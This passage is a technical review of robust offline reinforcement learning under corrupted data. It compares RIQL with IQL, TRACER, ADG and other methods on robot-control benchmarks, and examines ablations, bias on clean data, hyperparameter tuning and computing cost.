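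Earlier work had found little benefit from normalisation on clean data, but Yang and colleagues found that it improved IQL in most corrupted settings. They suggest that it stops features with large values from having too much influence. For example, if a joint speed has a standard deviation of 5 and a joint angle has one of 0.1, noise of one standard deviation in each feature is 50 times larger in the speed before normalisation and the same size in both afterwards.

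### Scores against IQL

Yang and colleagues tested RIQL on the same corrupted medium-replay data as the undefended algorithms. The table shows their published scores, averaged over the three robots.

| Corrupted entry | IQL, random | RIQL, random | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Actions | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Rewards | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
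| Next states | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |
| Average | 43.6 | 60.0 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

Gains on data with corrupted next states account for 59% of the total improvement under random corruption and 48% under adversarial corruption. With the remedies in place, corrupted states become the hardest case. Yang and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, since corrupting the states changes which states the policy trains on.

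With randomly corrupted next states, RIQL raises the score from 17.7 to 78.2 on Walker2d and from 1.3 to 51.5 on Hopper, but only from 36.7 to 43.1 on HalfCheetah. These scores are close to those with corrupted rewards on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but about 33 points lower on Hopper, where RIQL only partly undoes the damage.

Some of these averages are imprecise. Under adversarial next-state corruption, the standard deviation across the four seeds is 21.8 on Walker2d and 21.1 on Hopper, so each average has a standard error of more than 10 points. RIQL scores higher on Hopper under the adversarial attack (65.7) than under random noise (51.5), but that difference may be due to chance. IQL scores 1.3 in both cases, and RIQL's improvement over it is far too large to be due to chance.

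Tuning may also have favoured RIQL. Yang and colleagues chose its K, α and δ from 24 combinations, separately for each robot and type of corruption, but kept IQL's two main settings, β and τ, fixed. If all 24 combinations were equally good and each measured average had a standard error of 5 points, the best-looking combination would beat the typical one by about 10 points through luck alone. That could explain the 6-point gain with randomly corrupted states, but not the 39-point gain with corrupted next states.

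### Larger noise, better data and mazes

Doubling the random noise in next states lowers RIQL's average score on Walker2d and Hopper only slightly, from 64.9 to 61.8, as one would expect from the Huber loss. Doubling the adversarial attack lowers it more, from 63.2 to 48.0, mostly because of a drop on Hopper.

RIQL has less room to improve on IQL with medium-expert data, where IQL already averages 81.5 over the four random corruptions and RIQL averages 95.3. The largest gain is with corrupted states, where the score rises from 55.1 to 85.7. With corrupted next states, it rises from 83.5 to 96.5.

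On the four AntMaze tasks, RIQL averages 34.5 and IQL 19.4. The gain is largest with corrupted rewards, where the score rises from 5.6 to 33.0. With corrupted next states, it doubles from 18.1 to 36.6. RIQL makes little difference with corrupted actions, scoring 47.8 to IQL's 49.0. The spread is again large in places. On one of the medium mazes with corrupted rewards, RIQL scores 22.9 with a standard deviation of 17.9.

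### What other teams found when they ran RIQL

*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* reports a rerun of the official RIQL code with the published settings, but with two million training steps instead of three million. With randomly corrupted next states, RIQL averaged 55.5 and IQL 17.6, close to the original results. RIQL also kept a lead of about 8 points over IQL with corrupted states and with corrupted rewards, but its lead with corrupted actions shrank from 9.4 points in the original results to 1.4.

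Results for corrupted states are less consistent. Xu and Chen found that RIQL did no better than IQL under random corruption (averages of 33.5 and 34.7) but clearly better under adversarial corruption (43.2 and 31.1).

RIQL did worse still in *ADG*, which stores whole trajectories, so a corrupted state affects two neighbouring transitions. On the three full robot datasets, RIQL averaged 22.7 and IQL 28.1 when states were corrupted at random, and 28.1 and 36.8 when the corruption was adversarial. The two algorithms were about equal over all twelve tasks, which also include smaller datasets and tasks with a simulated kitchen and a robotic hand.

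These trajectories contain many wrong next states, but the remedies that worked well on separate transitions did not help. This is probably because V can learn a reasonable value for a wrong state when both copies contain it, which leaves fewer extreme targets for the Huber loss to limit. RIQL's large gains may therefore occur only when the two copies differ.

If so, a simpler defence exists for some datasets. When the transitions are still in their original order, each next state should equal the state in the following record, so a program could find every mismatch within an episode. If only the next states were corrupted, it could then restore each one by copying the state from the following record. The check would not work on shuffled transitions stored without their original order, and when both entries may be corrupted, a mismatch is not enough to identify which one is wrong.

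Corrupting all four elements of a transition at once also reduces RIQL's advantage. Yang and colleagues report a wide lead for RIQL when each element is corrupted at a rate of 0.1 or 0.2. At a rate of 0.3, Yang, Wang and colleagues, who developed TRACER, report average scores of only 20.3 for RIQL and 18.3 for IQL across random and adversarial corruption. If the four corruptions are independent, 76% of transitions contain at least one error at that rate, compared with 59% at a rate of 0.2.

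### Which component does the work

Yang and colleagues removed RIQL's three additions one at a time on Walker2d and Hopper. When they removed the quantile, they restored IQL's minimum of two Q-functions. They present the results as charts, so only the ordering of the versions is clear.

With all four entries corrupted at a rate of 0.2, removing any of the remedies lowered the score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most. The researchers attribute this to the Huber loss's effectiveness against wrong next states. But the data also contained wrong rewards, so this experiment alone can't show which errors made the Huber loss so useful.

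In separate tests with corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states, normalisation helped with all four. The Huber loss helped more with wrong rewards and next states, and the quantile helped more with wrong states and actions. This matches where the errors enter the Q loss, since rewards and next states enter through the target, and states and actions enter through the inputs.

The pattern supports the heavy-tail explanation's claim that wrong targets and squared loss cause the harm. It gives less support to the claim that the shape of the target distribution is what matters, because the Huber loss still helped when corrupted rewards hardly changed that shape.

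The doubled adversarial attack on rewards, which replaces 30% of rewards r with −2r, is a clearer example of the same point. A true reward of 3 becomes −6, an error of −9, which is small next to the value of a good Hopper policy. These errors have no heavy tail, as in the earlier example with 30% of targets at −100, but they lower the mean reward to 0.1r while the median remains r. On Walker2d, IQL scores 22.9 under this attack and RIQL scores 81.1. On Hopper, the scores are 24.7 and 35.5. RIQL's other components may have contributed to these gains.

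RIQL's quantile mattered less under wrong next states than under wrong states or actions. This is surprising because taking the minimum of two Q-functions, which the quantile replaces, contributes to IQL's collapse under wrong next states. Perhaps the Huber loss already stops most of the bad targets that start the collapse, leaving little for the minimum to amplify. Testing the Huber loss and the quantile separately and together, while recording the Q-values, would show whether this is right.

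### Later methods on corrupted next states

Several later methods aim to improve on RIQL, but few papers report results when only the next states are corrupted. The table shows the results from those papers, averaged over the three robots, with IQL for comparison.

| Method | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 18.6 | 9.3 |
| UWMSG | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| RIQL | 57.6 | 54.0 |
| TRACER | 56.5 | 53.8 |

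Ye and colleagues proposed UWMSG in 2023. It adds uncertainty weighting to MSG, so transitions with uncertain values count for less. The scores in the table come from Yang and colleagues. Yang, Wang and colleagues report even lower scores of 3.1 and 2.5.

TRACER matches RIQL when next states are wrong. Its average over all four kinds of corruption is only slightly higher, at 61.1 against 60.0 for random corruption and 58.1 against 56.2 for adversarial corruption. Its advantage is larger when all four entries are corrupted together, where it averages 24.5 and RIQL averages 20.3.

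TRACER may bring no improvement when next states are corrupted because it does not learn to predict them. It learns a distribution of returns for each state-action pair and uses variational Bayesian inference, a way to approximate the probability distribution of an unknown quantity given the data. TRACER trains networks to predict the recorded state, action and reward from the return distribution and the other entries. It then trains the return distribution to change little when a prediction replaces the recorded entry.

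TRACER does not reconstruct next states. Yang, Wang and colleagues left them out to keep the model's input shorter, so next states affect the return distribution mainly through the bootstrapped target, as in RIQL. According to the published equations, the weight that reduces the influence of high-entropy transitions applies to the reconstruction loss but not to the loss on the bootstrapped target. A wrong next state can therefore keep its full weight in the target loss, where TRACER relies on a Huber-style quantile loss.

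### Repairing the data before training

*ADG* takes a different approach and repairs the dataset before any reinforcement learning begins. It uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, in three stages:

1. A first model learns from the corrupted trajectories after the method adds enough extra noise to make clean and corrupted records look similar. This keeps the model from simply memorising the errors.
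2. The model estimates how much noise each record contains, judging it within a window of neighbouring steps. Records above a threshold count as corrupted.
3. A second model trains on the remaining records and uses them to denoise the ones that the first model flagged.

Any offline algorithm can then train on the repaired data. With randomly corrupted states, the repair raised the average score over the paper's twelve tasks from 24.9 to 37.4 for IQL and from 24.7 to 40.2 for RIQL. Under adversarial corruption, IQL rose from 32.2 to 37.9 and RIQL from 31.1 to 39.4. In both settings, plain IQL on repaired data did better than RIQL on unrepaired data.

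Deleting the corrupted records, with perfect knowledge of which ones they were, did not fully restore the algorithms' performance, especially with small datasets. Deletion also removes records that would correct the values of the next states in earlier records, which may be one reason to repair a wrong record instead of discarding it.

None of these results isolates dynamics corruption. The repair could in principle work on next states that were corrupted separately, but the paper's scores don't show how well it would do so.

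Sequence models also do better than RIQL in this setting. On the three full robot datasets with randomly corrupted states and no repair, the Robust Decision Transformer averages 46.9, about twice RIQL's 22.7. It can use earlier steps as context when one state is wrong, while RIQL uses only one transition at a time.

### A different optimiser

Xu and Chen change how the value network V trains, without altering the data or the loss functions. They use sharpness-aware minimisation, which first moves the network's parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most. It computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original parameters. This favours solutions where small changes to the parameters have little effect on the loss.

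Averaged over corrupted states and a mixture of corruptions, the change raised RIQL's score from 34.0 to 39.5 under random corruption and from 38.2 to 40.1 under adversarial corruption. Plain IQL gained more, rising from 34.5 to 44.4 and from 22.5 to 36.0. On Hopper with the adversarial mixture, however, RIQL's score fell from 60.4 to 49.8. Each result comes from three seeds, and Xu and Chen chose the size of the first step separately for each robot and type of attack.

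The paper, a 2026 AAAI student abstract, leaves out dynamics corruption, even from its mixture of corruption types. A smoother V might give more sensible values to corrupted next states, but flatness in the network's parameters does not guarantee smoothness in its inputs.

### Continuing to learn online

RPEX starts from an offline policy and continues training in the simulator, with corruption also affecting half of the new records. It freezes the offline policy and trains a second one alongside it. At each step, both policies propose an action, and RPEX usually picks the action with the higher Q-value. It also adds a term proportional to (Q − V)/π(a|s), which strongly discourages actions that look both bad and improbable.

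This selection rule adds little when next states are corrupted. Starting from the RIQL policies that average 55.5, RPEX reaches 63.9 after a million online steps, while continued RIQL training reaches 62.3. The choice of offline algorithm matters far more. RPEX reaches only 18.3 when it starts from IQL and continues with IQL's losses. RPEX's overall lead over continued RIQL training, 75.2 against 54.9, comes almost entirely from the other three kinds of corruption.

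## What the remedies cost on clean data

Any method that limits the influence of extreme targets also limits the influence of rare outcomes that really happened. Suppose an action leads to a value of 100 one time in ten and to 0 otherwise. Its correct value is the mean, 10. The median is 0, and the Huber loss with δ = 1 gives about 0.11. If the targets of 100 were recording errors, 0.11 would be nearly right, but a loss that uses only the targets gives the same estimate in both cases.

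The bias can change which action the agent prefers. An action that always leads to 5 is worse than this gamble, but it would look far better with the Huber estimates. A robust loss can also hide rare, very bad outcomes. If an action usually leads to 10 but leads to −100 one time in ten, its mean value is −1, while its Huber estimate is 9.89.

### When rare outcomes are real

The problem is worst when outcomes are random and rewards are sparse. Suppose a robot tries to open a door, succeeds one time in ten, and can try again after each failure. Success earns 100 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, the correct value of trying is about 92, because the robot will probably succeed before long. The Huber loss with δ = 1 gives about 11, and the median gives 0. Raising δ above about 8.3 would restore the correct value, but it would also give corrupted targets more influence on the estimate.

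The size of this bias depends on how large the threshold is compared with the genuine variation in the targets, so sparse rewards do not cause it by themselves. If a maze gives a single reward of 1 at the goal, all correct values lie between 0 and 1. Differences between them never exceed 1, so the Huber loss with δ = 1 behaves exactly like squared loss on them.

This problem is mostly absent from Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah because their simulators are nearly deterministic. Each state and action leads to one next state, so there are no rare outcomes for a robust loss to underweight. Most tests of RIQL have used these robots, where a robust loss should add the least bias. Some bias is still possible because a network smooths its estimates over similar states. For example, a network might give the same value to a group of similar Hopper states, where nine in ten are worth 250 and the rest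 are worth 0 because they lead to a fall. Squared loss would make that value 225, while the Huber loss would make it about 249.9, which barely reflects the risk of falling.

A robust loss also uses data less efficiently when the noise is harmless. For example, by standard large-sample formulas for normally distributed noise, a Huber estimate with a threshold of two standard deviations needs about 1% more data than the mean to be equally accurate. It needs about 11% more with a threshold of one standard deviation and 49% more with a tenth of one. The median needs 57% more. RIQL's threshold is a fixed number, so the same δ = 1 could require almost no extra data in one task and a fair amount in another.

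### Clean scores for RIQL and IQL

The main tables in Yang and colleagues' paper give each algorithm's average score on corrupted data and its average percentage loss compared with clean data. Clean scores can be estimated from these two numbers. For example, RIQL averages 60.0 under random corruption after a 17% loss, so its estimated clean score is 60.0/0.83, or about 72. This table shows these estimates.

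| Algorithm | Clean average implied by random corruption | Clean average implied by adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| RIQL | 72 | 72 |
| IQL | 63 | 61 |
| EDAC | 75 | 75 |
| CQL | 62 | 80 |

The two columns should agree because both describe the same clean data, but they differ by 18 points for CQL. The published percentages are probably averages of the percentage losses in the twelve separate experiments, rather than the percentage loss in the average score. This can be checked for BC, since its scores with corrupted rewards or next states are its clean scores. Under adversarial corruption, BC's average score falls by 13.6%, while its twelve percentage losses average 13.4%, the figure in the paper.

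We can get a better estimate by treating the clean score on each robot as a separate unknown. Two percentages can't determine three scores, but the HalfCheetah score can be estimated separately because scores there vary little. IQL and RIQL both reach 42 to 44 on HalfCheetah with corrupted rewards, so 44 is a reasonable guess for clean data. With that guess, the percentages imply clean averages of about 65 for IQL and 73 for RIQL. CQL's two percentages also become compatible with each other if, for example, its clean scores are 33 on HalfCheetah, 76 on Walker2d and 84 on Hopper.

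On Walker2d, this estimate gives a clean score of about 73 for IQL and 84 for RIQL. Yang and colleagues also plot Walker2d scores for corruption rates from 0 to 0.5, so the point at zero can be used to check both numbers directly. The scores under mild corruption are consistent with them. With corrupted rewards, RIQL scores 83 to 85 on Walker2d, and IQL scores 65 to 74.

RIQL therefore appears to do better than IQL on clean data, though its lead of about 8 points is uncertain. IQL's clean Hopper score is estimated at about 79, but its Hopper scores have a standard deviation between seeds of 15 to 19 points when actions or rewards are randomly corrupted. If clean scores vary as much, the average of four seeds has a standard error of 8 or 9 points, which alone makes the three-robot average uncertain by about 3 points.

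Besides using the Huber loss, RIQL normalises observations and uses more Q-functions, which could make up for any accuracy lost to the Huber loss. Even a real lead for RIQL on clean data would therefore not show that the Huber loss is harmless there. A direct test would train RIQL on clean data with and without the Huber loss, keeping all other settings the same.

EDAC probably does best on clean data. If its clean Hopper score is close to the 100.8 it reached with corrupted actions, its clean average is about 79, 5 to 6 points above RIQL's. But with randomly corrupted next states, EDAC averages 0.7 and RIQL 57.6. On these figures, if the data is either clean or corrupted in this way, RIQL has the higher expected score when the chance of corruption is above about 9%.

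Learning values can be a disadvantage when data are scarce. Xu and colleagues compared RIQL with BC on small datasets with corrupted states, actions or rewards. RIQL averaged 29.3 and BC 31.1 under random corruption, but RIQL led 30.1 to 25.5 under adversarial corruption. The gap was largest on three tasks with a simulated robotic hand, for which the researchers kept only 1% of the trajectories. When rewards were randomly corrupted, BC, which ignores rewards, averaged 69.7 on these tasks, and RIQL averaged 39.1.

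### Huber loss and squared loss in ordinary reinforcement learning

Studies of online learning with uncorrupted data compare the two losses more directly. In the best known, *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) trained DQN with each loss on four classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and on the five simplified Atari games of MinAtar. Squared loss did much better on all nine tasks, a stronger result than the one Yang and colleagues mention, which is that the Huber loss has no advantage. In some cases DQN with squared loss outperformed Rainbow, an algorithm that adds six improvements to DQN.

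The optimiser seems to matter. Obando-Ceron and Castro used Adam in these experiments, whereas the original DQN used RMSProp. They then compared both losses with both optimisers on 60 full Atari games. Squared loss with Adam did much better than the Huber loss with RMSProp, but when both losses used RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to do better. The Adam results are more relevant here because IQL and RIQL both use Adam.

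LunarLander, one of the control tasks, shows why a robust loss might be harmful on clean data. The lander loses 100 points if it crashes, gains 100 to 140 if it reaches the landing pad, and loses 0.3 for each step it fires the main engine. The largest rewards carry the most important information, and a Huber loss with δ = 1 limits how strongly they affect each update. This can't explain the MinAtar results, because no reward there is larger than 1.

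In other experiments, squared loss had no advantage over Huber loss. Patterson, Liao and White (2022), in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions*, also used MinAtar, but with QRC, a form of Q-learning that corrects the gradient and doesn't need a target network. They ran each version 30 times on each of the five games, using the best settings for that version. The version with Huber loss did slightly better than the one with squared loss, and the difference was statistically significant. Given the small rewards, they weren't surprised that the difference was small. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) compared the losses while tuning Rainbow on full Atari games and found no benefit from squared loss.

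How much the Huber loss lowers performance on clean data therefore depends on the algorithm, its optimiser and the size of the rewards. These experiments also tested online agents, which, unlike offline agents, can correct a bad estimate with new data.

When part of a dataset is known to be clean, a user can keep squared loss for that part, as Qiao and colleagues do.

### The cost of quantiles and clipping

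Taking a low quantile of several Q-functions penalises actions whose values are uncertain, including good actions that are rare in the data. Suppose a common action is worth 100 and a rare one 103, and the estimates from five Q-functions have a standard deviation of 1 for the common action and 5 for the rare one. The table compares the two actions using the average penalties for normally distributed estimates. The last column shows the weight of each copy of the rare action in IQL's policy loss, relative to a copy of the common one, with β = 3.

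| Quantile | Common action | Rare action | Relative weight of the rare action |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | 99.5 | 100.5 | 20 |
| α = 0.1 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 0.17 |

The policy still favours the better action with α = 0.25, but with α = 0.1 it favours the worse one, even though none of the data are corrupted. Medium-replay datasets may be especially prone to this error because they contain few good actions among many poor ones. The median avoids this penalty but doesn't protect against uncertain state-action pairs. Compared with IQL, α = 0.25 may do no extra harm, because IQL already takes the minimum of two Q-functions, which is slightly more pessimistic.

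Target clipping leaves every correct target in clean data unchanged if the interval contains every correct value. A narrower interval introduces bias. If good Hopper states are worth up to 300 but a user clips V(s') at 200, states worth 250 and 300 produce the same target apart from the immediate reward, so the targets no longer reflect which state is better. In the opening gamble, clipping values at 50 would lower the mean from 10 to 5, making the gamble look no better than the safe action.

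Trimming can completely remove a genuine outcome. For an assumed corruption rate of 1%, Maity and Mitra's method trims about 12% of the rewards at each end. If a correct reward of 100 occurs one time in ten and the reward is otherwise 0, the upper cutoff is 0 and so is the estimated mean. The method avoids this problem for next-state values because it takes their ordinary mean.

### Settings chosen for each corruption

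Yang and colleagues tuned RIQL's number of Q-functions K, quantile α and threshold δ separately for each task and type of corruption. The table shows how many of the 24 main robot experiments and the 16 AntMaze experiments used each value.

| Setting | Robots (24 experiments) | AntMaze (16 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| K | 5 in 20, 3 in 4 | 3 in 14, 5 in 2 |
| α | 0.25 in 13, 0.1 in 9, 0.5 in 2 | 0.25 in 8, 0.5 in 8 |
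| δ | 1 in 12, 0.1 in 6, 3 in 4, 0.5 in 2 | 0.5 in 8, 0.1 in 6, 0.05 in 1, 1 in 1 |

The robot experiments used 11 different combinations, none more than four times. Someone with a real dataset usually doesn't know which entries are wrong and may have no clean simulator in which to test the candidate policies. They could estimate each policy's return from the logged data, but those estimates would contain the same errors as the training data.

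Based on Yang and colleagues' tests with all four entries corrupted, K = 5, δ = 1 and an α between 0.1 and 0.25 are a reasonable starting point. The main results use the tuned values, so they don't show how much performance a user would lose by using one combination throughout. The paper's equation and its appendix also conflict on δ, so anyone copying its value has to deal with the discrepancy.

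Yang and colleagues report that a Gaussian policy, which outputs a distribution over actions, was more stable and needed less tuning than the single-action policy they used in their main experiments. The single-action policy could do better on average at higher corruption rates, but only with more careful tuning. The Gaussian policy may therefore be safer for users who can't test many settings.

TRACER also uses a Huber threshold. Yang, Wang and colleagues varied only this threshold on Hopper and found that it can affect the results considerably.

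| Corruption | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, next states | 52.6 | 57.5 | 45.1 | 44.0 |
| Adversarial, rewards | 82.2 | 61.3 | 56.7 | 51.3 |

With corrupted rewards, changing the threshold changes the score by 31 points. The best threshold also differs between the two corruptions, although each score comes from only two seeds and the differences in score with corrupted next states could be due to chance. Lower thresholds should do more harm on clean data with random outcomes, so choosing the threshold by its performance on corrupted data could increase that harm.

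### Setting a threshold from the data

Xu and colleagues offer one way to adapt a cutoff to the data. During training, their Robust Decision Transformer tracks the mean and standard deviation of its prediction errors for actions and rewards. If an error is unusually far above the mean, it treats the recorded action or reward as corrupted and replaces it with its own prediction. They found that a cutoff parameter of about 5 worked well. The printed rule divides the error's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, but also multiplies the cutoff by the standard deviation. The extra factor makes the rule depend on the units of the data, so it may be a mistake.

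Without that factor, the rule flags errors more than five standard deviations above the mean. A high corruption rate can defeat it, because wrong records also increase the standard deviation. Suppose a fraction c of the errors are equally large and the rest are zero. Each large error then lies

√((1 − c)/c)

standard deviations above the mean. This is more than 5 only if c is below about 3.8%. At c = 30% it is only 1.5, so the rule would flag nothing. Real errors vary in size, and the model may learn to predict the clean labels well before it checks for outliers, so the rule can work better in practice than in this example.

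For RIQL, a user could instead set δ to a multiple of the median absolute residual, which a small share of extreme targets would barely change. The threshold would then scale with the rewards. It would still fail in the opening gamble, because the one-in-ten outcome barely affects the median either. The residuals also change as the values improve, so a threshold based on them early in training might limit the influence of correct targets that the learned values have not yet reached.

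Knowledge of the system can help in choosing a threshold more than the residuals alone. If an engineer knows that a machine behaves almost deterministically, conflicting outcomes for nearly identical states and actions are probably errors, and a low threshold is safe. If the same action can really succeed or fail, as with a medical treatment, a low threshold could remove the outcomes that matter most.

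### Computing time

Yang and colleagues timed RIQL at 9.2 seconds per epoch of 1,000 steps and IQL at 8.7. The difference adds only about 25 minutes to a full run of just over seven hours. They timed EDAC at 14.1 seconds, CQL at 22.8 and the Decision Transformer at 28.9, so RIQL is also faster than most of the alternatives.

TRACER takes 19.4 seconds per epoch, about twice as long as RIQL. Yang, Wang and colleagues obtained this figure by timing both methods on their own hardware and scaling the result to match the published time for RIQL. They attribute the extra time to the 32 samples TRACER draws for each return distribution and to the networks that reconstruct states, actions and rewards.

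Tuning RIQL can take far more time than its extra operations add. At 9.2 seconds per epoch, training all 24 combinations of K, α and δ once would take about 184 hours on the same machine, and training each with four seeds would take about a month.
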